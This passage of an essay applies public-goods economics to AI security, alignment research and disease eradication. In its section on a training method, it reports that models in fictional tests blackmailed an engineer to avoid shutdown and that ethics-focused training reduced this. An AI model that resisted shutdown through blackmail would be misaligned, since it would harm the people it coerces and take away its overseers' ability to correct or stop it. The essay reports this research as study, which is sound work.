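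Checking is slower because it still takes skilled people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, so their maintainers do the checking. VulnCheck says that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Outside security firms, by contrast, confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Curl is an unusually hard test because earlier audits had removed most of the easily found flaws, but its maintainers still had to read all the reports.

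Because each stage depends on the one before it, the slowest stage limits the whole process. Suppose searchers find 1,000 real flaws a month, checkers can confirm 200 and maintainers can repair 100. Another 500 discoveries or 50 confirmations would only lengthen a queue, but a maintainer who can repair 20 more flaws would raise repairs to 120. Contributions add up within a stage, but the process as a whole is only as strong as its weakest stage. An extra report can also do harm by taking up a maintainer's time, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

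Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched about 530 of the flaws Anthropic reported. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458, even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller because some reports are false alarms or describe bugs that maintainers have good reason to leave alone.

Repairing a flaw in shared software is best-shot. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. One good patch to the library works for all those devices, and a second patch for the same flaw adds nothing. Repairs to different flaws do add up, but somebody has to make each one, and usually only the owner can repair commercial software.

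Installing a patch depends on the weakest link within a network but adds up across separate networks. If an attacker who gets into one computer can reach the rest of an organization's network, the network is only as safe as its least protected machine. When organizations have separate networks, each one that finishes installing the patch adds to the number of safe networks. Suppose there are 100 networks of 20 computers each, and 95 per cent of the 2,000 computers have the patch. If the 100 unpatched computers are scattered at random, only about 36 networks have no weak machine, compared with 95 if the unpatched computers are all in five networks.

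Patching every machine in one network after another therefore protects more organizations than patching most machines everywhere. One unpatched computer matters less, though, if an organization puts internal barriers between its machines, like the inner walls in Brooks's version of the island. A worm that spreads from one organization to another makes that computer matter more, because it joins networks that seemed separate.

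Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release the fix, but Anthropic cautions that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. Users who haven't are at greater risk once the patch is public, because attackers can study the change to work out what was wrong. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch is available before publishing the flaw's details, to give users time to update.

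### A training method that others can copy

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has similar stages. Researchers look for a method, somebody finds one that works, and then each developer has to apply it.

A good example is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that misbehave when working on their own. In fictional tests, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

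Kutasov and colleagues ran many of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 per cent of the time across three such tests. They first trained it on thousands of similar situations in which the model had behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Training it on answers that also reasoned about ethics lowered the rate to 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much of this text lowered it to about 1 per cent.

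They then tried training examples that were less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. These worked as well as the largest earlier dataset with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader test of its behavior. The most important step in preparing the examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 per cent.

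The search for this method was partly summation, because the team learned from many versions of the data, including those that failed. The published result, like other discoveries, is closer to best-shot, because any developer can read the method without repeating the failures. A second method can still help, though. In the same week, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) published a related technique, with code, in *Model Spec Midtraining*. It trains a model on documents about its intended values before the usual alignment training begins.

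A training method doesn't transfer as easily as a software patch, though. The wolfSSL patch repairs the same code wherever people use it, but another company's model may respond differently to the same training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that undocumented details may matter. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models, do not fully understand why some of their techniques work, and cannot rule out dangerous behavior that their tests miss. Developers who repeat the work on other models would therefore add useful evidence even if they discovered nothing new.

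Developers may still not use the method. In a research agenda with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them.

The benefits of this method can add up even if some developers don't adopt it. Misbehavior that nobody prompted is a kind of accident, so the harm depends on how many people use each model and for what. A developer with half the market prevents about half of such accidents by adopting the method, whatever the others do. The exception is when a single failure could be catastrophic for everyone, because one careless developer could then cause more harm than all the careful ones prevent.

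### Why money is the usual problem

Suppose it costs $20,000 to find and repair a flaw in a free software library, and the repair would save each of 1,000 companies $500 in expected losses. The work is worth 25 times what it costs, yet no company would pay for it alone. If they split the cost evenly, each would pay $20. If one refused, the others would each pay about two cents more, and the repair would still protect all 1,000. A single refusal therefore does almost no damage, but the flaw stays open if every company refuses.

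Anthropic's figures fit this account. In three weeks, users of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws, many times the number of open-source patches on its dashboard at the time. Anthropic says this is mainly because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private disclosure. A company that repairs its own product also keeps more of the benefit.

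Sometimes one user has enough at stake to pay for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it regardless of what others do. If one of the 1,000 companies stood to lose $50,000, it would do best to pay the whole $20,000 itself. Anthropic has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts, which protects the package's other users too. But large companies will mostly choose software they use themselves, so a library that many small organizations depend on could still be left unprotected.

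More contributors generally help with this work, as Varian's model predicts for summation goods, and they help most at the slowest stage. Anthropic's $100 million in credits paid mainly for using its AI model, while its $4 million in donations went to groups that support the people who handle reports of flaws. Partners also use the AI model to write patches, so the credits support some repairs too, but checking and repairing open-source flaws still depends on scarce human time.

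### When safety research also improves capabilities

Developers may have a reason to keep safety research to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability entanglement" to describe how work on safety can also make AI systems more capable, and how some safety measures require advanced capabilities. Sharing work that makes systems more capable can help a competitor or a hostile military, and safety measures that require advanced capabilities may be useless to a developer that lacks them.

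Glasswing shows how close the overlap can be, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But Anthropic could share the results without sharing the model. A patch for wolfSSL reveals only one of the thousands of flaws the model could find.

A training method is harder to divide in this way because the method is itself the result. Li and colleagues found that two models given the same later training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. A developer could use this technique to teach honesty, but someone else could use it to teach loyalty to a government or company. Even well-meant uses have commercial value, because customers will pay for an agent they can trust to work alone.

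Bengio and colleagues argue that sharing much of this research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. But they also say doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to selling AI agents. If so, a developer that solves those problems first could lose a competitive advantage by publishing its solutions.

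Whether a developer publishes a safety method depends on how the sales it would lose compare with its own share of the safety benefit. Suppose a method would reduce risks by an amount worth 4 to each of five developers, including the discoverer. If publishing costs the discoverer 2 in lost sales, it gains on balance and publishes. If publishing costs it 6, it keeps the method secret, even though the five would gain 20 in safety between them and most of the lost sales would go to the other four.

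Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* despite competing with companies that could use it, so the overlap does not always stop developers from sharing. But published papers are a biased sample because they leave out methods that developers found too valuable to share. Outside funding for safety research can help with both problems if it requires publication, since a university or nonprofit has no sales to lose. The recipient would still have to consider whether publishing a method could help someone build a more dangerous system.

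## Laboratory games in which the lowest effort sets the result

In theory, contributors to a weakest-link good have no reason to free ride, but they may all settle for too little effort. Economists have tested both predictions by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play games in which each person's earnings depend on the group's lowest, highest or total effort.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) was an early comparison of the three rules. People contributed one after another in some games and simultaneously, by sealed bid, in others. Results from the sequential games strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. In the simultaneous games, players made only partial progress towards the best outcome.

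A small example shows why taking turns helps. Two players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the shared level minus their own effort. In the best-shot game, the higher effort sets the shared level. A first player who gives nothing can expect the second to give 10, because the second then earns 10 instead of 0, and the first earns 20. In the weakest-link game, where the lower effort sets the level, the first player does best to give 10, because the second will see this and match it, and both earn 10.

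### Ten players and one low choice

Now suppose ten players choose at the same time, and each earns twice the lowest effort minus their own. If all ten choose 10, each earns 20 − 10 = 10. If one drops to 0, that player earns 0 and the other nine lose 10 each. The player who dropped is 10 worse off than before, so nobody profits from slacking. But choosing 10 risks losing money, which choosing 0 never does.

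Suppose each of ten players chooses either 10 or 0. A player who chooses 10 earns 10 if the other nine do too and loses 10 otherwise, so choosing 10 is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine choose it is above one half. If they decide independently, each must be at least 93 per cent likely to choose 10. A player who chooses 10 can expect to earn 2.6 if that likelihood is 95 per cent, but to lose 2.25 if it is 90 per cent, in which case 0 is the better choice.

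All ten players can therefore end up choosing low effort because each fears that one other player will. A player who trusts the other nine may still doubt that they trust each other, and anyone who expects a single person to play safe should play safe too. Economists call this doubt about what others will do strategic uncertainty. It can remain even when everybody knows the rules and wants the same result. It grows after a bad round, because a player who goes back to 10 alone will lose 10 again.

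### Large groups and pairs

The best-known test is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives a detailed account of it. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose efforts from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, and each student earned

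$0.20 × (lowest effort) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60

per round. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. Somebody who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the students usually learned only what the lowest effort had been.

The students' first choices varied widely, but their effort then fell sharply. By the tenth round, 72 per cent were choosing 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups.

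The researchers then made effort free for some of the same groups. In the first round, 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the researchers restored the cost of effort, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood that high effort was better for everyone, but they would not pay for it while they doubted that the others would.

Pairs did much better if they stayed together. With the same payoffs, 90 per cent of players in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

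Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, later ran the game for 30 rounds in fixed groups of 8 and 24. Effort again cost half of what it earned if everyone matched it, so the break-even calculation from the ten-player example applies to a choice between effort levels 7 and 1 in both experiments.

| Players in a fixed group | How likely each of the others must be to choose 7 | What happened |
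|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% of players reached 7 |
| 8 | 91% | 3 of 8 groups reached 7 for a time; 4 sank towards 1 |
| 14–16 | about 95% | The lowest effort fell to 1 in all 7 groups |
| 24 | 97% | The lowest effort was 1 in every round in all 3 groups |

These results fit Harrison and Hirshleifer's findings. The weakest-link rule removes the gain from free riding, but players still have to trust one another, and the risk of doing so grows with the number of players. Taking turns reduces the risk because later players can see what earlier ones did. Low effort in a weakest-link game is therefore poor evidence of selfishness, since a player who chooses 1 may want the same outcome as one who chooses 7.

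Group effort is less likely to collapse when one person cannot lower the result alone. Crawford describes a later experiment by the same researchers in which earnings depended on the group's median effort. Almost every group of nine settled at its initial median instead of falling to the lowest effort. Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, a survey of this research, caution that the two games also had different penalties for deviating from the group's minimum or median, so the change from minimum to median may not explain the whole difference.

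### What restores high effort

The easiest remedy is to let players talk. In two-player games that Devetag and Ortmann review, players often missed the better outcome when they could not communicate, and still missed it fairly often when only one could send a message. The failures stopped when both could. In a version of van Huyck's game, players made non-binding announcements of the effort they intended to choose, and they moved quickly to high effort. Riedl and colleagues are less optimistic, reporting that communication and leadership work in very small groups but have mixed results in somewhat larger ones.

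Costly signals can help players coordinate even when they don't talk. Devetag and Ortmann describe two experiments in which players bid for the right to take part or paid a fixed price for it, and coordination failures disappeared. This is probably because players who paid expected to earn the money back, which requires high effort.

Another remedy is to start with small groups that coordinate well and gradually add players who know the group's history, as Weber did in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. According to Riedl and colleagues, groups of up to nine reliably stayed above the lowest effort, though they rarely kept to the highest. About a third of the groups that grew to twelve reached the highest effort at times. Slow growth can also reduce free riding. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) found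 more cooperation when groups grew slowly than when they grew fast in a game of voluntary contributions to a public good.

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested whether money could help groups recover after they had failed. In each firm, four students played the employees and chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten. Each employee lost 5 points for every hour they chose and gained 6 points for every hour chosen by the employee who worked least. After ten rounds, at least one employee was choosing 0 hours in 45 of the 58 firms.

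The researchers then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms. Of the 38 firms that had a minimum of zero when their bonus rose, 15 had all four employees at 40 hours ten rounds later, while 11 still had a minimum of zero. Firms whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve.

The size of the raise made no difference, although the largest should have worked best. Working harder makes sense only if an employee is 94 per cent sure of each colleague at a bonus of 6, 85 per cent sure at 8 and 71 per cent sure at 14. Yet 7 of 24 failing firms reached full effort with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of 14 with the smaller bonuses. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal for everyone to try again together. It worked better when several employees responded strongly at once. In related experiments, recovery was much less likely if employees could see only the lowest effort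 instead of everybody's.

The improvement sometimes lasted after the researchers cut the bonus from 14 back to 6. They did this in ten firms, eight of which had a minimum effort above zero before the cut. Four of those eight kept or regained their earlier level, and the other four fell below it. A temporary increase in the bonus can therefore have a lasting effect, but eight firms give only a rough estimate of how often it does.

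Choosing partners had the largest effect. In a second version of their game, Riedl and colleagues let players decide each round whom to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. Each player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among their partners, and players with more partners earned proportionally more. All players could see everyone's past choices.

Nine out of ten groups of eight reached a minimum effort of 7 within ten rounds. In the groups of 24, more than 98 per cent of choices were 7 from the ninth round until the last, when a few players chose lower effort. Total earnings were about 45 per cent higher than in fixed groups of eight, and 64 per cent higher than in fixed groups of 24.

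Players achieved this by excluding those who chose low effort, even though the exclusion cost them money in the short run about half the time. More than 70 per cent of the excluded low contributors then raised their effort, and their partners took them back. After about ten rounds, almost everybody was interacting with everybody else. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that partner choice helps even when exclusion costs the excluded player nothing. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports similar success when players could leave groups and merge them.

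In these games, excluding someone protects a player only because the excluded person's effort no longer counts toward the minimum that sets the player's result. An AI developer that refuses to deal with a careless rival doesn't get this protection, because criminals can still use the rival's model.

### A threshold that nobody knows

In the games described so far, each increase in the lowest effort brings a small reward. But some protection works only above a threshold, and people may not know where it is. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this situation in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* with 580 students in groups of ten.

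Each student had 20 tokens. The first ten cost €0.10 each to contribute and the rest cost €0.50 each. Every contributed token paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. The weakest-link rule required every student to reach the threshold, while under summation only the group's total counted. In the main comparison, the threshold was either known to be 15 tokens per person (150 in total under summation) or equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20 (100 to 200 in total).

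Under the weakest-link rule, groups were highly successful when they knew the threshold and almost always failed when they didn't. The payoffs may explain this. With a known threshold of 15, equal contributions are a Nash equilibrium only at 0 and 15, and 15 is clearly better. If the threshold is unknown, every equal contribution from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium, as is 0. Contributing 20 is best if everyone does it, but a student who goes from 10 to 20 pays another €5 and gains almost nothing if anyone else stops at 10. Students therefore no longer have an obvious number to aim for, which brings back van Huyck's problem.

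Under summation, uncertainty made no significant difference, which is harder to explain. An extra token raises the chance of reaching an unknown total by about one percentage point, worth €0.15. Even with the €0.05 return, this is well below the token's €0.50 cost, so uncertainty should increase free riding. In earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, uncertainty had cut the success rate from 80 to 10 per cent. Carlsson and colleagues point out that their students mostly kept their promises, unlike those in the earlier studies, and had no practice rounds, but they cannot say for certain why the results differ, so the effect of uncertainty under summation is unsettled.

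The promises were non-binding pledges that students made before the second of two rounds. Under both rules, groups reached the threshold more often with pledges, and the improvement was larger under weakest-link. Students were more likely to keep their pledges when others had pledged similar amounts. But the main results come from this second round, so pledges were not enough to get weakest-link groups to a threshold they didn't know.

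### Equal players, small stakes and no saboteurs

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception outside the laboratory, because real groups can usually talk, watch each other and try again. The payoffs in van Huyck's game are also unusually harsh, since effort costs half as much as it can earn. If the benefit were 20 times the cost, each of ten players would need to be only about 72 per cent sure that any given other player would make the effort.

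These games also make success easier than it would be in real life because the players almost always have identical costs, so the same level of effort suits all of them. Reassurance would not help with a contributor like the high-cost developer in the first section, who stopped early because of the cost rather than doubts about the others.

The players also have no reason to want the group to fail. Suppose ten people have learned to trust each other and choose 10, but an outsider bribes one of them to choose 0. The other nine lose 90 between them, while a suspicious group that chose 0 from the start would have lost nothing. Pledges and slow growth build trust, so they increase the damage a saboteur can do.

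The stakes are also small. A student in van Huyck's experiment could earn between about $6 and $35 in a two-hour session. Multiplying every payoff by the same amount would not change the break-even odds for someone who cared only about average earnings, but people may be more cautious when they could lose a lot of money.

### AI agents in the same game

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight language models play the ten-player game with the same payoffs as in the example above. Each model played 50 simulations of five rounds. About 64 per cent of the play came close to the best outcome, whereas people in such games typically fall to an average effort of 3 or 4 out of 10.

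The weakest-link game was the easiest of the six. In a public-goods game, where agents could keep their tokens or pay them into shared pools, only 2.4 per cent of the play came close to the best outcome. This difference fits the theory's prediction that free riding is a smaller problem when the lowest effort sets the result than when contributions add up, although the two games also differed in other ways. Across all six games, larger models came closer to the best outcome, as did agents told to consider what the other players were thinking.

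The agents' success is weak evidence that AI systems from different developers would trust each other. Each simulation seems to have used ten copies of one model, and an agent whose partners reason exactly as it does faces much less uncertainty about their choices than a student playing with strangers. The models may also have learned about this famous game in training, and they had no money at stake. However, Kumar and colleagues found that models that chose higher efforts in the game also produced more accurate scientific reports when they worked in teams with a shared budget.

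## Smallpox and polio: getting the last country to finish

Governments that try to eradicate a disease face the same weakest-link rule as the players in the laboratory, who had equal costs and little to lose. But governments' costs are very unequal, and the work can take decades. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, led the campaign that ended smallpox in 1977. Its campaign against polio began in 1988 and has not finished.

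### The level at which a disease dies out

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), starts from R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, one case infects (1 − p)R₀ people. The disease dies out once this number falls below 1, which happens when p passes 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is 83 per cent. Measles is more than twice as infectious, so its threshold is about 92 per cent or higher. If a polio vaccine worked in 90 per cent of recipients, a country would have to vaccinate 93 per cent of its population to make 83 per cent immune.

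Eradication requires every country to pass the threshold, so it depends on the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ. Suppose nine countries of equal size immunize 90 per cent of their people and a tenth country, of the same size, immunizes 40 per cent. The average is 85 per cent, which is above the polio threshold, but each case in the tenth country still infects 3.6 others. The disease survives there and can return to the other nine, as smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa.

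Barrett points out that the lowest national vaccination rate determines whether eradication succeeds only because people mix mostly within their own countries. If everyone in the world mixed evenly, only the global average would matter. A virus goes wherever its host happens to go, so more travel makes the average matter more. In AI misuse, movement makes the weakest safeguards matter more, because misusers who switch systems look for them.

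### Two places to settle

Barrett first asks what happens if people decide for themselves whether to get vaccinated. Suppose that vaccination, with its side effects and lost time, is a tenth as bad for a person as catching the disease. Once the chance of infection drops below one in ten, the next person is better off not getting vaccinated. Because the people already vaccinated protect the rest, voluntary vaccination always stops short of the threshold.

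A government can go further because it counts the benefit to everyone. It can also stop vaccinating once a disease is gone from the whole world, which gives it a second reason to finish.

In the international part of the model, c is the cost of immunizing one person and b measures the harm from infection. In a country's risk, α is the weight on infections at home and 1 − α is the weight on infections abroad. If identical countries control the disease separately, each immunizes a share 1 − c/(bR₀(1 + α)) of its people. If they cooperated to control the disease but not to eradicate it, the share would be 1 − c/(2bR₀). Here are the results for R₀ = 6, c = 3, b = 1 and α = 0.5.

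| Situation | Share immunized | Cost per inhabitant, including illness |
|---|---|---|
| Each country controls the disease separately | 67% | 2.67 every year |
| Countries cooperate on control | 75% | 2.63 every year |
| Every country eliminates the disease | 83% | 2.50 once |
| One country holds out after the others finish | 42% in that country | 1.98 every year in that country |

Eradication costs less than a single year of control, but the first and third rows are both Nash equilibria. A country that reaches 83 per cent alone can't stop vaccinating, because infections keep arriving from abroad, so a country will pay the one-off cost only if it expects the others to pay theirs. The students in van Huyck's experiment had the same difficulty, and the same kind of reassurance should help.

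### When reassurance is not enough

Barrett's main result is that "coordination will not always suffice to sustain full cooperation". The last row of the table shows why. Once every other country has finished, infections stop arriving from abroad, and the last country's yearly cost falls from 2.67 to 1.98 even though it immunizes fewer people. The last country therefore has less reason to finish, and it also ignores what the others would gain if it did.

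With these numbers, the last country still wants to finish, since a cost of 2.50 once is better than 1.98 every year. Barrett proves that with other numbers it may not want to, even if all countries are identical. The problem is easier to see if the last country has higher costs.

Suppose that war or difficult terrain raises the last country's cost of finishing from 2.50 to 50 per inhabitant. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, avoiding a yearly cost of 1.98 is worth about 40, so finishing would leave it 10 worse off. Nine other countries of the same size each spend 2 a year to keep the disease from coming back, so each would gain 40 if the last country finished. They could cover its loss for little more than 1 each. Promising to eliminate the disease at home would not change the last country's decision, because they have already done so.

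If finishing cost 30 instead, the last country would gain 10 by doing it. It might need a loan or help organizing the work, but nobody would have to pay it to make finishing worthwhile. At a cost of 50, somebody has to pay or pressure it, as with the high-cost developer in the first section.

### Smallpox: a cheap campaign that almost ran out of money

WHO's members voted in 1959 to eradicate smallpox but provided little money. A more serious campaign began in 1967, after members approved a budget of just $50,000 for each country that needed a program. Barrett reports that the budget passed by only two votes. During the campaign's first seven years, cash donations totaled less than $200,000 a year. Money was still short in the last months before transmission stopped.

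Few public investments have paid off as well as smallpox eradication. Barrett's 2003 paper puts the ratio of benefits to costs at about 90:1, using data from WHO's history of the campaign. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) gives a global ratio of more than 400:1.

Which costs are counted can explain much of the difference. The campaign cost about $298 million, of which $98 million was international money and $200 million came from the countries that still had smallpox. It saved the world an estimated $1.42 billion a year in the costs of illness and vaccination. Discounted at 3 per cent, the future savings are worth 483 times the international spending and 159 times the total spending. At 5 per cent, they are worth 95 times the total. A ratio above 400 is therefore consistent with counting only the international money, and a ratio near 90 with counting all the spending and discounting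 future savings at a higher rate.

Eradication depended on the weakest country, because vaccinating Brazil more thoroughly could not make up for a gap in India. Funding, however, could be added together across donors. A dollar bought the same vaccine whichever government gave it, so each donor could hope that another would pay.

The free riding is surprising because the United States had enough at stake to pay for everything itself, which is the condition for what Olson calls a privileged group. It no longer had smallpox, but in 1968 it was still losing about $150 million a year to vaccination, side effects and checks on travellers. If it had paid the whole $98 million of international spending, the savings from eradication would have covered that in eight months. Barrett writes in the 2007 paper that, in theory, the financing should not have been vulnerable to free riding, yet the campaign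 "very nearly failed".

Part of the reason was that an earlier campaign against malaria had failed, which made governments wary. But Barrett notes that donations stayed small even after the smallpox campaign had shown that eradication was feasible. A high return for the donor is evidently not enough to get a summation good funded.

The campaign could succeed on so little because most countries with smallpox wanted to be rid of it. They paid two thirds of the cost themselves. India had started its own program a month after the 1959 vote, but it failed, mainly for administrative reasons. By one estimate, India spent $17 million a year on the later campaign and gained $150 million a year from eradication. India already wanted to end smallpox, but it needed a workable strategy and help carrying it out.

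### Polio: from 125 countries to two

Polio has been harder to eradicate than smallpox. Smallpox caused a rash that anyone could recognize, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine protected people for years. Poliovirus can spread without causing symptoms, so health workers need laboratory tests to find it. The campaign's original deadline was 2000 (Health Policy Watch, *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*), but polio was still endemic in six countries in 2003, down from 125 in 1988.

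In 2003, leaders in the northern Nigerian state of Kano stopped taking part in polio vaccination, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. Polio spread through Nigeria and to about ten other African countries, and then to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. WHO eventually persuaded the Kano leaders to resume, but by then health workers had to run special campaigns across an area with more than 300 million people.

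During the boycott, the European Union declined to pay for Nigeria's national vaccination program because it thought the money would be wasted. Donors' contributions may add up, but donors have less reason to give if they expect the weakest link to fail anyway, so one refusal to vaccinate can reduce funding as well as protection.

A half-finished polio campaign can also create its own outbreaks, because the oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that vaccinated children excrete. Where most people are immune, the excreted virus can help by immunizing a few of the rest. But if too few people are vaccinated, it can keep passing from person to person until it regains the ability to paralyze. WHO (2026) reports 86 vaccine-derived cases in its African region by July 28, up from 80 in the same period of 2025, and no cases of wild polio.

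Wild polio remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 21 cases in 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026) and 50 in 2026 by early November (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026). Pakistan's eleventh case of 2026 followed on December 1 (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* gives 2026 as the target for ending endemic transmission, a target that can no longer be met.

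Polio keeps spreading between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghan officials blame their outbreak on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, while Herriman reports that the virus in this year's first three cases in Khyber was genetically linked to Afghanistan. The two countries have therefore synchronized some of their vaccination campaigns. Neither can eliminate polio alone, so at this stage they need to coordinate with each other as well as get outside help.

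Pakistan's effort also shows how much work the last cases take. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026) describes the year's third nationwide campaign, planned for December 12 to 18. It aims to reach more than 45 million children, or about 4.5 million for each case found in 2026.

### Who pays for the last cases

Donors have given more than $21 billion since 1988 to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and the Gates Foundation. Without adjusting for inflation, that is about 70 times the cost of ending smallpox. GPEI's *Donors & Financing* puts the budget for 2022 to 2029 at $6.9 billion. The earlier budget, which ran only to 2026, was $4.8 billion.

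GPEI (2025) planned for a 30 per cent budget cut in 2026 and reported a funding gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029. Reuters (2025) attributed the shortfall largely to a worldwide retreat from foreign aid, led by the United States. In December 2025, donors pledged $1.9 billion, including about $1.2 billion of new money, which reduced the gap to $440 million. Levin (2026) reports in *World Polio Day* that Britain has since decided to end its direct funding.

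The Gates Foundation pledged $1.2 billion and the service club Rotary International pledged $450 million. The five governments that GPEI lists pledged a total of $271 million, more than half of it from Pakistan. Canada and Saudi Arabia had made multi-year pledges in 2024. When a government withdraws, a foundation can replace the money, as we would expect of a summation good. But no donor can make up for the children vaccinators miss in Khyber by immunizing children in another country.

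A shortage of money can still weaken the weakest link, depending on what GPEI cuts. GPEI says it will reduce some activities according to risk, which should protect the places where the virus is spreading. But cuts elsewhere could make new outbreaks harder to detect.

Donors also get a less certain return from eradicating polio. Smallpox vaccination could stop soon after the disease was gone, but countries that stop using the oral polio vaccine need another way to protect children in case vaccine-derived virus is still circulating. The injected alternative costs more and is harder to give. If vaccination has to continue, eradication saves less money, and donors have less reason to pay the last country to finish.

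### Cannot, will not and does not believe

Barrett's 2007 paper attributes part of the difficulty with smallpox to countries that lacked the capacity to eliminate it. The best help for them is often vaccine, trained staff, laboratories and a method that already works elsewhere. Cash is less useful to a health ministry that has nobody to run a campaign. Pressure can do harm if it takes scarce officials away from treating patients to answer complaints.

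A country that could finish but would lose by doing so needs compensation or pressure. International bodies have little power to compel anyone, so they mostly draw attention to the problem and make it inconvenient. GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status* explains that WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014 and has issued temporary recommendations to affected countries ever since. Some countries also ask travellers for proof of vaccination, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*. Restrictions on its citizens' travel may matter to a government that would otherwise tolerate a few cases of polio.

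Kano fits neither description, because its leaders could have vaccinated and would have gained from it. But they believed, or said they believed, that the vaccine was harmful, whereas in Barrett's model everyone agrees about what a vaccine does. A larger payment might have made the leaders more suspicious, and additional free vaccine would have been useless.

The reason a country falls short can also change. Two decades after the boycott, Nigeria seems to be held back more by limited capacity than by unwillingness. In a meeting record from GPEI (2025), it reported a 43 per cent fall in detections of vaccine-derived virus, with large reductions in Kano itself, and named insecurity and lack of funds among the remaining obstacles.

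### Proving that the virus has gone

One infected district can restart the disease, so someone has to check the countries that say they have finished. In August 2026, the WHO Regional Office for Africa announced that polio outbreaks in five countries were over, following technical assessments (*Five African countries end polio outbreaks*, 2026). WHO's emergency committee also reviews each country's status and monitors countries for another 12 months after judging them free of infection. At its September meeting, 21 countries and territories changed status.

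Surveillance can meet the usual standards and still miss polio, as happened in Sudan. In 2004, health workers there found the virus more than three years after the last reported case, and laboratory analysis showed that one type had been circulating undetected the whole time.

The main way to find polio is to test children who suddenly become paralyzed, most of whom turn out to have something else. WHO's African region had reported 17,174 cases of sudden paralysis by July 28, 2026, down from 20,104 in the same period of 2025. Late reports may account for some of the drop. But if the budget cut has weakened the search, low polio counts will become less reassuring.

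### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer with no safety staff resembles a country without a health service. Other developers or a government could give it tested filters, an outside evaluation or the time of experienced engineers. Such help is hard to divert to other uses, and one set of tools can serve many developers. Offering it can also show why a developer's safeguards are weak. A developer that accepts and uses the tools probably lacked the means, while one that turns them down may have commercial reasons to stay permissive.

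Refusal is only a rough guide to what a party wants, though, because it can come from distrust of the supplier, as it did in Kano. A Chinese developer might want better safeguards but reject an American rival's screening software for fear that it leaks data. In that case, an evaluator that both sides trust could achieve more than a larger subsidy.

Free help will probably achieve less in AI safety than it did against smallpox. India used the help it received because Indians were dying of the disease. A developer bears little of the harm from misuse of its model, so it may leave a free safety filter switched off.

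Z.ai lacked both the means to release GLM-5.3 safely and the incentive to withhold it. Free engineering help would probably not have produced safeguards that survived publication, and Z.ai had a commercial reason to publish.

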